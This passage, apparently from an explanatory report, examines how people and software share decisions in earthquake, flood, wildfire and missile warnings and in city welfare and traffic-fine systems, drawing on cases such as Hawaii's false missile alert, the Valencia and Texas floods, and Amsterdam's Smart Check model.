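| 10% | 27% | 70% | 71% | −49% |

Someone who only has to crouch under a desk should accept the lowest alert threshold, even though seven in ten alerts will be needless. When responding is expensive, that threshold does more harm than having no alerts at all. Minson and colleagues give the example of a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

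The threshold therefore has to suit the action, and no single setting suits everyone. As in the approval rule, the choice depends on how the harm of a missed alert compares with that of a false alarm, which engineers cannot settle alone. ShakeAlert's operators set the minimum magnitude at 4.5, below the level at which damage is likely, because the software sometimes underestimates magnitude. The federal alert system requires an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0.

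The system's operators intend its low thresholds to send alerts even to people who may feel little shaking. This happened on the morning of 24 June 2026, when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in rural Mendocino County set off alerts for more than a million people, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). The alert gave a magnitude of 6.0, and *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert* (Barmann, 2026) reported that people in San Francisco felt little.

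### Requiring independent evidence

People also decide how much evidence the software needs. Data from five stations supported the Nevada alert, but three of those stations shared a communications fault, so requiring more stations might not solve the problem.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of five stations has a one in 1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. If the stations fail independently, the chance that all five do so at once is one in 10^15. If three of them depend on one link that fails just as often, it takes only three separate failures, and the chance is one in 10^9, a million times higher. A designer should therefore count independent power supplies and data routes as well as stations.

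Phones have the same weakness on a larger scale. Agreement among thousands of phones is poor confirmation of an earthquake if something else, such as thunder, shook them all. Timmer (2025), in *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*, reports three false alerts among about 1,300 events in Google's system. Thunderstorms caused two, and an unrelated alert that made many phones vibrate caused the third.

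If issuing an alert requires evidence from another station 30 km farther from the source, the P-waves need another five seconds to get there, and the blind zone grows by about 17 km. Filtering out bad readings at each station causes less delay. *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning* (2019) tested three programs that distinguish earthquakes from noise and found that they missed between about 0.3% and 1.1% of earthquake recordings. A few missed recordings usually only delay an alert, because other stations still detect the earthquake, but a few noise recordings mistaken for earthquakes can cause a false alert.

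Designers can also start from the number of false alarms they are willing to accept. *A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) sets the detection threshold this way, for example at one false alarm a year. If the software evaluates a new signal every minute, this limit allows one false alarm in about 526,000 evaluations. A city council can discuss "one false alarm a year" more easily than a threshold in a detection algorithm. The public should also hear how many earthquakes the system could miss because of the chosen limit, and by how many seconds alerts could be delayed.

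### Testing, cancelling and reviewing

Before a change goes live, engineers can test the software on recordings of past earthquakes. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* does this for the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey with one of ShakeAlert's algorithms. It simulates both detection and alert delivery at three intensity thresholds, and maps where alerts would have come too late. Such tests should include earthquakes that the engineers did not use to tune the software. They should also include recordings of broken instruments, garbled data and thunderstorms, because software that detects every past earthquake may still fail when a cable is faulty.

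A person can correct an alert after it goes out. Yaareb Altaweel, a USGS geophysicist, told Reuters that duty seismologists had immediately corrected exaggerated magnitudes in the past. To cancel a false alert, the operator needs authority to act without waiting for a superior, and a prepared message that goes to the same phones as the alert, because a social media post reaches different people. The operator must also be careful, because cancelling a correct alert could bring people out from under their tables just as the shaking starts.

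Public review is slower but can prevent the next error. USGS publishes a summary after ShakeAlert messages, and its summary of the false alert was generated about five minutes after the event. The agency gave a preliminary explanation of the causes within six weeks. Google took more than two years to disclose how badly its system had underestimated the 2023 earthquake, and had earlier told the BBC that the system "performed well". Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, warned that some governments might decide not to build their own systems because Google already has one. They can judge whether to rely on Google's system only if Google publishes its failures promptly.

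### False alarms and public trust

There is little evidence that too many false alarms make people stop responding to earthquake warnings, which is the usual argument for caution. Some findings suggest otherwise. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reported that 79% of survey respondents who got an alert but felt no earthquake still found it very helpful. Minson and colleagues suggest that needless alerts might serve as drills, though they did not test this.

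The results of the Marmara survey, which had about 67,000 responses, were more mixed. People who had felt no shaking did not rate the alert as less helpful, but they were more likely than others to say they would trust the next one less. Even so, only 398 of them said this, while 1,022 said their trust had not changed. The loss of trust was concentrated among people whose alert came after the shaking. If this holds generally, a human check intended to protect public trust could damage it by making more alerts late. But timeliness cannot fully explain the changes in trust, because among the countries that Mousavi and colleagues compared, respondents in the United States most often got the alert before the shaking and were the least likely to say they would trust it more.

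All these respondents chose to answer, and people who had switched the alerts off in annoyance could not take part. An alert for a real earthquake that someone didn't feel also differs from one for an earthquake that never happened. The surveys also don't show whether alerts cause injuries. At least 359 people were hurt in Istanbul during the Marmara earthquake, mostly because of panic, and the survey could not measure whether the alerts had calmed people or frightened them. In *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* (McGuire, 2025), a USGS seismologist describes research on the negative outcomes of alerting as limited. USGS could start by asking people who received the Nevada alert whether they have since turned their alerts off, and whether they took cover the next time their phone sounded.

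## Flood, fire and missile warnings that a person must send

Officials usually have minutes or hours to decide on a flood or wildfire warning, but only seconds for an earthquake. They can use that time to stop a false alert, choose the right area or tell people what to do. But the warning may come too late if the official is asleep, undecided or unsure who is in charge.

### From forecast to phone

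A warning goes through six steps, and software can do part of the work in each.

| Step | What software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | River gauges, radar and satellites send readings automatically | Residents and emergency crews report what they see |
| Forecast | Models predict rainfall and river levels | A forecaster decides whether to issue a watch or a warning |
| Decision | At most, notifies an official that a river has passed a threshold | An official with legal authority decides whether to alert or evacuate people |
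| Wording | Fills in a template and sometimes translates it | A duty officer writes or approves the text |
| Target area | Converts the chosen area into coordinates | A duty officer draws the area or picks zones on a map |
| Transmission | Passes the message to phone networks and broadcasters | A duty officer presses the button |

The law often reserves the third step for a named person. In Texas, only local officials can order an evacuation, according to the Texas Legislature's *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026). Mayors are responsible for their towns, and the county judge, an elected head of local government, is responsible for the rest of the county. The National Weather Service can send its most serious flash flood warnings straight to phones, but it cannot order anyone to leave.

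Some local systems are designed to send warnings without waiting for a person to decide. Travis County, Texas, wants flood sirens that stream gauges set off automatically and that staff can also trigger remotely, as FOX 7 Austin's *Travis County still working on plans to install flood warning sirens* (2026) reported.

AI is used in disaster warnings mainly for forecasting and translation. By 2026, weather agencies were running AI forecasting models alongside conventional ones, and the National Weather Service had used AI to translate its warnings. In *Keeping humans in the loop*, the emergency managers Kates and Martuscello propose that AI agents also analyse incoming data and write routine reports, while people keep making the decisions. They also want managers to stay able to work by hand, since many of the most capable systems need a network connection, which a disaster can cut. Their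 article is an opinion piece and does not test whether teams of people and AI agents issue better warnings. Writing the alert, which AI could do in seconds, was not the main problem in any of the four cases below.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended with the words "This is not a drill". Two minutes earlier, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had begun an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The supervisor telephoned the officers coming on duty with a drill message that mistakenly included the same sentence, according to preliminary findings by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator (MPR News, 2018).

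The drill's instructions also identified it as a test, but one officer failed to hear or understand them and sent a real alert. The agency did not require a second officer to confirm such an alert, according to the FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The two shift supervisors had also misunderstood each other, which left the drill without enough supervision.

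Hawaii's emergency management agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that its alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the phone and broadcast systems that had carried the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. It had no plan for correcting a false alarm, as Next TV's *FCC* reported. An early cancellation stopped the system from repeating the alert but did not send a new message to phones. Staff still had to work out which kind of message they could send, and write it, while people were looking for shelter.

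The officer's mistake explains the alert but not the 38-minute delay in correcting it. Hawaii's own inquiry blamed weak management controls and poor software design as well as human factors, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

### The missing boundary in Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, after two days of devastating wildfires, Los Angeles County officials prepared an evacuation warning for people near a new fire, the Kenneth Fire in the San Fernando Valley. They made the right choice, but the software failed to carry it out and sent the warning to the whole county, which has ten million residents.

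A congressional inquiry led by Representative Robert Garcia found that the officials had set the target area correctly, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The county's alert software, made by Genasys, should have uploaded the outline of that area to IPAWS, the federal system that forwards alerts to phones. Garcia's office attributes the false alert to the software's failure to do so. Genasys did not notify the officials that the outline was missing, so they did not know, according to the Long Beach Post. The text of the alert did not name a place, so people far from the fire could not tell that the warning was meant for someone else.

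A second mistaken alert went out the next day. In emails obtained by ABC News, staff reported that they had no active alerts and that every attempt to control the error had failed.

The cause remains uncertain. Genasys believes a network disruption may have prevented the software from saving the outline. Garcia's report suggested that the consultants reviewing the county's response to the fires look into this explanation, but their review left out the alert. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, county officials said this was because the review covered only two other fires and Garcia's office had already dealt with the alert.

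Whatever broke the connection, the system should not have sent the alert to everyone when the boundary was missing. The software could instead refuse to send an alert without a boundary, and show the officer how many people it will reach. An officer who wants to warn one neighbourhood would notice the figure of ten million. If a danger threatens the whole county, the officer could select the whole county. Garcia's report also recommended that alerts state the area and the time, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure*. People could then recognise a misdirected warning.

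### Valencia's late alert

On 29 October 2024, floods killed 233 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government's phone alert went out at 20:11, after the Poyo ravine had overflowed into nearby towns. A judge in one of them, Catarroja, is investigating Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and her deputy Emilio Argüeso. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) describes the inquiry into the *dana*, as this type of storm is called in Spanish. Much of the timeline comes from witnesses who may want to defend their own conduct.

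- 07:31: The national weather agency told regional civil protection staff that its red warning, the highest level, now covered the province's southern coast. It called again five minutes later to correct an entry that had put the red warning in the northern interior. These times come from a chronology by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024).
- 17:10 to 17:38: Jorge Suárez, a senior official in the region's emergency service, proposed a phone alert twice. Ara's *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch* reports that he wanted to warn people below the Forata dam, which might have collapsed, and not the towns along the Poyo.
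- 17:45: Suárez had a draft. According to his testimony in Rallo (2025), in *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*, doubts about the wording, a videoconference with mayors, and changes to words and accents in Spanish and Valencian then held it up.
- Shortly after 18:00: The national government asked the region to send the alert, Ara reported.
- After 19:00: Senior officials learned how severe the flooding was from pictures and mayors' phone calls. Staff now had to enlarge the target area, which caused a further delay, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*.
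- 19:55: Pradas told José Manuel Cuenca, the regional president's chief of staff, that things were "very bad" and that an alert would go out. Ara's *Mazón's right-hand man when Pradas wanted to impose a lockdown* reports that he opposed sending it to the whole province.
- 20:11: Phones received a message that advised people to avoid travelling.

In a ruling quoted by Crónica Económica, the judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, wrote that plenty of information had arrived in real time, and she does not think a lack of it caused the delay. She wrote that the people with the power to decide may have ignored it, misunderstood it or failed to act on it. According to Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*, she also noted that the technical validation of the alert took only 2 minutes and 35 seconds, and argued that the alert could have gone out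 at 17:20.

However, an alert at 17:20 would not necessarily have reached the towns where most people died, because Suárez had proposed it for the area below the dam. Officials had that specific proposal and hesitated. Separately, some technicians had worrying information about the Poyo but were overloaded and did not pass it on to their superiors in the next room. A rule that forced a quicker decision would have fixed only the hesitation. Getting the Poyo information through required someone whose only task was to bring new readings to the decision-makers.

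The witnesses also disagree about who had authority. One technician testified that Pradas had forbidden staff to send anything until she approved it, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. Pradas pleaded inexperience and said she had relied on the technicians, according to Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* (2025). Ara's *A senior Emergency Services official claims* (2025) reported that she also denies that the changes she requested delayed the alert. Her lawyers argue that the region had no protocol for using the phone alert, according to a news summary, Particle's *Pradas Appeals Ruling to Keep Valencia Flood Case Open*. If that is true, it would help explain the confusion, though a minister could still have sent the alert. Cuenca wrote to Pradas that there should be no confinement, but he maintains that his messages were not binding orders.

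The content of the alert mattered as much as its timing. An early draft, which the judge obtained in December 2025, ordered people to stay indoors, while the final version only discouraged travel. La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025) reported that in February 2025 she had called the final alert "notably late" and wrong in its content, because many victims died at home, in garages or on the street. But staying indoors could also be fatal. In November 2026, according to Marco's *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (2026), she described confinement as the wrong measure for ground floors and garages. People on the ground floor needed to go upstairs, and people in garages needed to leave their cars and get out.

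No court has yet decided whether anyone committed a crime. According to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026), the judge found "clear indications" on 14 October 2026 that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of Valencia city. The regional high court twice refused to investigate Carlos Mazón, then regional president, because it saw no solid evidence that he was directly involved in the decision to send the alert. The judge has heard 690 people and extended her inquiry to 30 April 2027, according to Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026). She cannot recover the messages that Cuenca deleted, because WhatsApp does not store their content, but she is still seeking records of when he sent messages and to whom.

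### The missing officials in Kerr County

In Kerr County, Texas, the officials who should have taken the decision were not at work. The flood of 4 July 2025 killed at least 135 people in Texas, 117 of them in this county, where two more are still missing. The Texas Legislature's report on the flood contains most of the timeline:

- Early afternoon, 3 July: A flood watch for the county took effect, with a warning of possible flash floods. The state's emergency management division also sent alerts and held planning calls, but local officials did not have to take part.
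- 1:14 a.m., 4 July: The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning. It described the danger as life-threatening and named the community of Hunt, near a girls' summer camp called Camp Mystic.
- About 3:00 a.m.: The river gauge at Hunt showed about 10 feet. The camp's director began to evacuate the cabins closest to the river.
- 5:10 a.m.: The river peaked at 37.52 feet.
- Between 5:00 and 6:00 a.m.: The county judge, Rob Kelly, woke up at a house on Lake Travis, near Austin. He could not give legislators an exact time, as The Texas Tribune's *Top two Kerr County emergency officials say they were asleep* (2025) reported.

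The county never sent its own alert through the federal system, which could have reached nearly every mobile phone in the area, according to Grist's *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*. The county's emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, and had left nobody on watch. The sheriff had gone to bed without worrying about the weather, The Texas Tribune reported from a legislative hearing in Kerrville.

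The county's plan for such a night named the fire marshal as the coordinator's successor and the county commissioners, in order of seniority, as the judge's. But successors can only take over if someone tells them they are in charge. After a flash flood warning, the plan also required "high readiness", which "may include" notifying the public and evacuating low-lying areas. Because the plan said "may", the warning at 1:14 a.m. did not oblige anyone to do either.

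Unclear authority and gaps in information made things worse. Grist reports that dispatchers delayed some local alerts while they sought a supervisor's approval. The county had no sirens, and the river authority had put off building a flood warning system after the state refused to fund it, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). A better system would have told officials more about the river, but they already had enough reason to be awake. Warning fatigue is also a poor excuse, at least at Camp Mystic, where only two flash flood warnings had applied during its summer seasons since October 2007.

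A prompt county alert might not have saved the 28 people who died at the camp, because campers and counsellors were not allowed phones in their cabins and, according to the written emergency plan, were supposed to stay there during a flood. The director was awake and following the weather. Until about 3:00 a.m., everyone could have walked the short distance to higher ground, but nobody used the loudspeakers to tell them to go. A warning system therefore has to include the people who receive an alert on behalf of others, such as camp directors, and give them instructions they can carry out immediately.

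### The second Texas flood

Another flood tested the county's improvements in July 2026. The Guadalupe River rose 32 feet in four hours at Center Point, as high as the year before, according to The Nation's *A Second Year of Central Texas Floods Reopened Old Wounds* (2026). The Nation counted two deaths across Texas, while Grist counted three. Martinez, Foxhall and Ashby (2026) reported in *Key differences spared Texas lives in second straight July flood* that emergency responders credited better tools and preparation.

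It is hard to know how much the new warnings contributed. The storm lasted several days, which gave people more time to leave, fewer visitors were camping by the river, and residents remembered the previous flood. Two weeks before the storm, the county had installed its sirens but not finished the plan for activating them, according to *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Grunau and Satija, 2026). Paul Welch, who lives near Comfort, checked the river authority's new website at midnight and went to bed reassured, but a neighbour's phone call woke him four hours later.

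### Approvals, templates and corrections

Two-person approval would have given Hawaii a chance to stop its false alert. It works best if the second officer checks a different source, for example by calling the military command, since two officers who hear the same misleading message may make the same mistake. In Los Angeles, a second officer would have seen the same correct map and approved the alert. In Kerr County, twice as many people would have had to be awake to send a warning.

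Templates written in advance save time when people disagree about the wording. Valencia could have settled the accents in both languages months before the flood, and written separate instructions for people on upper floors, on ground floors and in garages. But a finished message is easier to send by mistake, and a general one may give dangerous advice. The software should therefore require the officer to fill in the place, the time and the action people should take.

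A correction prepared in advance addresses the delay in Hawaii. As with earthquake alerts, it should go to the same phones as the original alert, and it should identify the alert it withdraws so that people do not ignore a different warning that is still valid. Before sending it, the officer needs positive evidence that the danger does not exist. While the agency checks, it can say that it is verifying the alert and that people should stay in a safe place.

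### Triggers and deputies

Officials can agree beforehand which reading triggers which alert, so that they don't have to debate the threshold during a storm. In Kerr County, they could have agreed on a specific action to take as soon as a flash flood warning was issued.

Triggers fail when the disaster differs from the one planners imagined. Even an excellent trigger for the Forata dam would not have warned the towns on the Poyo. A resident of Sandy Creek in Travis County raised a similar objection to her county's plan, telling FOX 7 Austin that a gauge measures the water at the gauge, "not where people live". Planners therefore need a trigger for each watercourse, and officials must remain free to send an alert before any trigger is reached.

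Every decision-maker also needs a deputy. The officer should confirm at the start of each shift that they are on duty. If no confirmation arrives, or if the officer does not answer within a few minutes during an emergency, the duty should pass to the deputy. Without a fixed time for this handover, each may assume that the other is acting. Conflicting rules cause similar trouble. Los Angeles County's *Los Angeles Windstorm and Fire Event Alert and Evacuations After Action Review* found that conflicting policies had confused decisions about evacuation.

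### A river gauge with a 15-minute veto

Even with a deputy, an alert that needs approval will not go out if nobody answers. With a timed veto, the software sends the alert after a set period unless someone stops it. Suppose floodwater takes 150 minutes to travel from a gauge to a riverside village, and people there need 60 minutes to receive an alert, wake up and reach high ground. That leaves a decision window of 90 minutes.

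- 2:00 a.m.: The river passes the trigger level. The software prepares the alert from a template and rings the duty officer.
- 2:15 a.m.: The veto period ends. If nobody has objected, the alert goes out.
- 3:30 a.m.: The decision window closes.
- 4:30 a.m.: The water reaches the village.

The veto takes up 15 minutes, a sixth of the window. In that time, the officer can look at a camera, check another gauge upstream or phone someone who lives by the river.

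The next table compares this arrangement with others over 1,000 triggers, of which 200 are false because of debris or a faulty sensor. Each officer has a 90% chance of answering in time. An officer who answers has a catch rate of 80% and a wrongful override rate of 5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that officers err independently.

| When the alert goes out | Missed alerts | False alerts |
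|---|---:|---:|
| Only if two officers both approve | 215 | 6 |
| Only if one officer approves | 116 | 36 |
| Only if one officer approves, with a deputy who steps in if the first does not answer | 48 | 40 |
| After 15 minutes, unless one officer vetoes it | 36 | 56 |
| After 15 minutes, unless two officers both veto it | 2 | 96 |
| Immediately | 0 | 200 |

Sending alerts automatically unless one officer vetoes them, instead of waiting for that officer's approval, prevents 80 missed alerts and causes 20 more false ones. That is clearly worthwhile for a flood at night. Appointing a deputy achieves most of this improvement, so an authority that cannot legally send alerts automatically should at least do that.

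Compared with sending every alert immediately, giving one officer a veto prevents 144 false alerts but also blocks 36 correct ones. If a missed alert does more than four times as much harm as a false one, the village is better off without the veto. If two officers must agree on a veto, it blocks only about two correct alerts and still prevents 104 false ones. Where a missed alert is much worse than a false one, the common two-person rule should therefore apply to stopping an alert rather than sending it. An authority may reasonably choose differently for missile alerts, because a false one can cause panic across a whole state.

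A veto should also expire. If the river keeps rising, the software should prepare the alert again and ring both officers, since 90 minutes is enough time for several checks.

The same 15 minutes would be too long for people beside the gauge. At Hunt, the river rose about 27.5 feet in 130 minutes, an average of more than three feet every 15 minutes. An alert there has to start from the weather warning or from a gauge farther upstream. If the warning at 1:14 a.m. had started a 15-minute veto period, the county's alert would have gone out at 1:29 a.m., about an hour and a half before the camp began to evacuate.

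Finally, the designer has to decide what the software does if the gauge stops reporting. A flood can carry the gauge away, so the software should not take a lost signal during heavy rain to mean that the river is low. It should ring the duty officer and the deputy, and send the alert after the same 15 minutes unless they confirm from another source that the village is safe.

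## Benefit checks, fines and digital assistants in city government

City officials rarely have to decide as quickly as they would in a flood. A benefits office has days or weeks for most decisions, so an official could nearly always check a file before anyone loses money. The main limits on this check are usually which files the official receives and whether they contain information the software has not already used.

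### Three ways to divide the work

Dutch welfare tops up a low income, so the city has to deduct what a recipient earns. In The Hague, software makes this deduction by itself in simple cases and passes the rest to employees. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Automatic verification of income on Social Security benefit*, it has done this since April 2025, using wage data that employers report. The software follows fixed rules and does not learn. A file goes to an employee, who can change the result, if data are missing, the situation does not fit the rules, the income is not yet known, or the amount exceeds €150.

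According to the register entry, the software calculates "without error" but does not recognise errors in payroll data. Suppose an employer reports €140 that a worker never received. The record looks complete and the amount is below the €150 limit, so no city employee sees the file. If this happens every month, the recipient loses €1,680 a year. Recipients usually no longer have to submit payslips, which saves them trouble but removes the document that would have exposed the mistake. The city could reduce this risk by adding a yearly limit and showing recipients the wage figure behind each deduction.

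In about 2017, Trelleborg, a Swedish city of 40,000, became the first municipality to fully automate decisions in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation*. The city named the software Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker. According to OECD OPSI, a collection of public sector innovations, the aim was to free staff from routine work so they could help people become independent.

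"Fully automated" seems to apply to only part of the work. In a monthly chart presented by Schlyter (2018), of Trelleborg municipality, the automated share appears to be 63% to 79% for calculating benefits but only 26% to 37% for deciding and paying them. If these are shares of all applications, people still decided most cases. Schlyter also reports that the number of people leaving welfare for work or study rose from 369 in 2016 to 450 in 2017, while welfare payments fell by 11%. The city wanted both results, but payments would also fall if the economy improved or if the new process turned away people who were entitled to help. Trelleborg would have to recheck a sample of its refusals to tell these explanations apart.

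Eticas Foundation's *Trelleborg automated social benefits management*, which relies on earlier work by AlgorithmWatch, reports that the city cut its caseworkers from 11 to three and did not tell applicants about the system. Three caseworkers would struggle to process applications by hand if the software failed. Publishing the program did little to help applicants. AlgorithmWatch found that an analysis of the source code explained little about how the system made decisions, but revealed that the personal data of hundreds of people had wrongly become public.

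The Dutch register also lists a system that only advises. It checks welfare applications against fixed rules and prepares the decision, but an employee always makes it. In Sweden, robots take over parts of the investigation and propose a decision that social workers may then review, according to Stockholm University's research project description *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance*. If this review is optional, staff can stop doing it when they get busier, and decisions then become automatic without any change to the software. Experiments, unlike job descriptions, can show how often officials correct such proposals.

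The history of Smart Check, which selected cases for Amsterdam's investigators, is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and the results of its tests.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Before Smart Check, a caseworker reviewed every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It expected Smart Check to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

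The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up how much each feature raises or lowers the score, so an official can see what contributed to a flag. The model's 15 features included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity. An explainable score can still be wrong. An investigator can see that having several addresses raised the score, but not whether people with several addresses really make more errors.

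The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than 50% of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people under the old process. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement.

This mismatch affects what a score means. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating, and the model learned to give such a mixture accurate probabilities. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications are worth investigating, the starting odds are 0.07 to 0.93 instead of even, and the same evidence gives

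1.27 × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

An applicant who seemed more likely than not to warrant investigation would have had about a 9% chance of doing so. This calculation is simplified, since the 7% itself depends on caseworkers' judgement, but it shows how a threshold that worked on the training data could flag far too many people in practice.

### Why two fairness measures disagreed

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

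The table shows four measures that Lighthouse Reports calculated for this first model. A flag is wrong if the application did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Share flagged | All flags ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ applicants who did not warrant investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
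| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

These percentages imply that, out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 403 did not warrant investigation, and the model flagged 177 of those (44%). Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 530 did not warrant investigation, and the model flagged 137 of those (26%). Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants were therefore 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged.

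The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is instead higher for the Dutch applicants. Of the 531 non-Dutch applicants the model flagged, 177 (33%) were flagged wrongly, compared with 137 of the 346 Dutch applicants (40%). The non-Dutch group had more wrong flags, but the gap in correct flags was larger (354 to 209), because 597 of its 1,000 applications warranted investigation, compared with 470 for the Dutch. An investigator deciding how far to trust a flag needs the false discovery rate, while an applicant who has made no mistake needs the false positive rate to know the risk of being investigated.

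A better model would not necessarily remove the conflict. If it flagged 30% of the applicants who did not warrant investigation and 50% of those who did, in both groups, the false discovery rate would still be 29% for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that these trade-offs are mathematically unavoidable if the groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation.

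Yet that difference came from the judgement of city staff. If they were too quick to label applications from non-Dutch people as worth investigating, some of the 354 "correct" flags were also wrong, and the model treated this group worse than any of the four measures shows.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. Under this choice, people who do not warrant investigation can still face a higher risk of being flagged in one group than in another. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 150 out of 1,000 applicants in each group, the shares would be equal, but among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch and 28% of the Dutch.

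### The reweighting and the pilot

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. They did the reverse for cases that did not warrant investigation. This weakened the link the model learned between non-Western nationality and suspicion. In tests, the gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

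However, the reweighting corrected only for nationality. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still hide discrimination against some of them, such as migrant women.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that a flagged application warranted investigation barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

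The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it examined the numbers of correct and wrong flags. But Lighthouse notes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so there were no results from the old process in the same months to compare it with. The city could have avoided this by randomly assigning some applications to caseworkers.

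Calling the bias test inconclusive is easier to defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, a difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in 12. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing. His team could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate, and the city had made that assurance a condition for continuing.

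### Where people could change the outcome

Caseworkers unknowingly influenced Smart Check long before anyone reviewed a flag, because their past judgements became the labels the model learned from. The city also tested the caseworkers' own process for bias, which few organisations do before they automate, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The model's first version had the opposite bias, so it had not simply reproduced theirs.

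Investigators normally saw only flagged files, so retraining the model on their findings would have given it a lot of data about people it had already flagged but little about the errors it missed.

The people Smart Check would affect could advise the city on it but could not stop it. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their advocates, first discussed the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Although the council objected to the whole idea, the city responded with technical changes, removing age and some other variables, and continued with the project.

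Elected politicians had that power, but city council members did not hear of the project until March 2023, after years of development. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. City staff had followed nearly every recommendation for responsible AI, and their tests gave the alderman the evidence he needed to end the pilot.

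Rotterdam had no such evidence when it used a model to look for welfare fraud. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Journalists fought for more than a year to obtain the material they needed, and in 2023 they reported that the model was biased against women, parents and people whose native language was not Dutch. Rotterdam eventually suspended it. Both cities had biased models and staff who handled the flagged cases. But an official who opens one file at a time cannot see that a model selects too many mothers, so someone has to count the flagged cases by group.

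### Bus-lane fines in New York

Traffic fines seem easier to review because each comes with a picture. In New York, cameras on public buses record vehicles that block bus lanes and stops, and drivers receive fines by post. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, lists 76 routes in the programme and credits it with faster journeys. Streetsblog NYC's *ACE in the Hole* (2025) cited MTA figures of a 5% overall increase in speed and 20% fewer crashes involving buses.

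The system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 were legally parked in spaces that interrupt the bus lane but were missing from the software. Most of the others had apparently broken the rules, but during the 60-day period when drivers on a new route should get only a warning.

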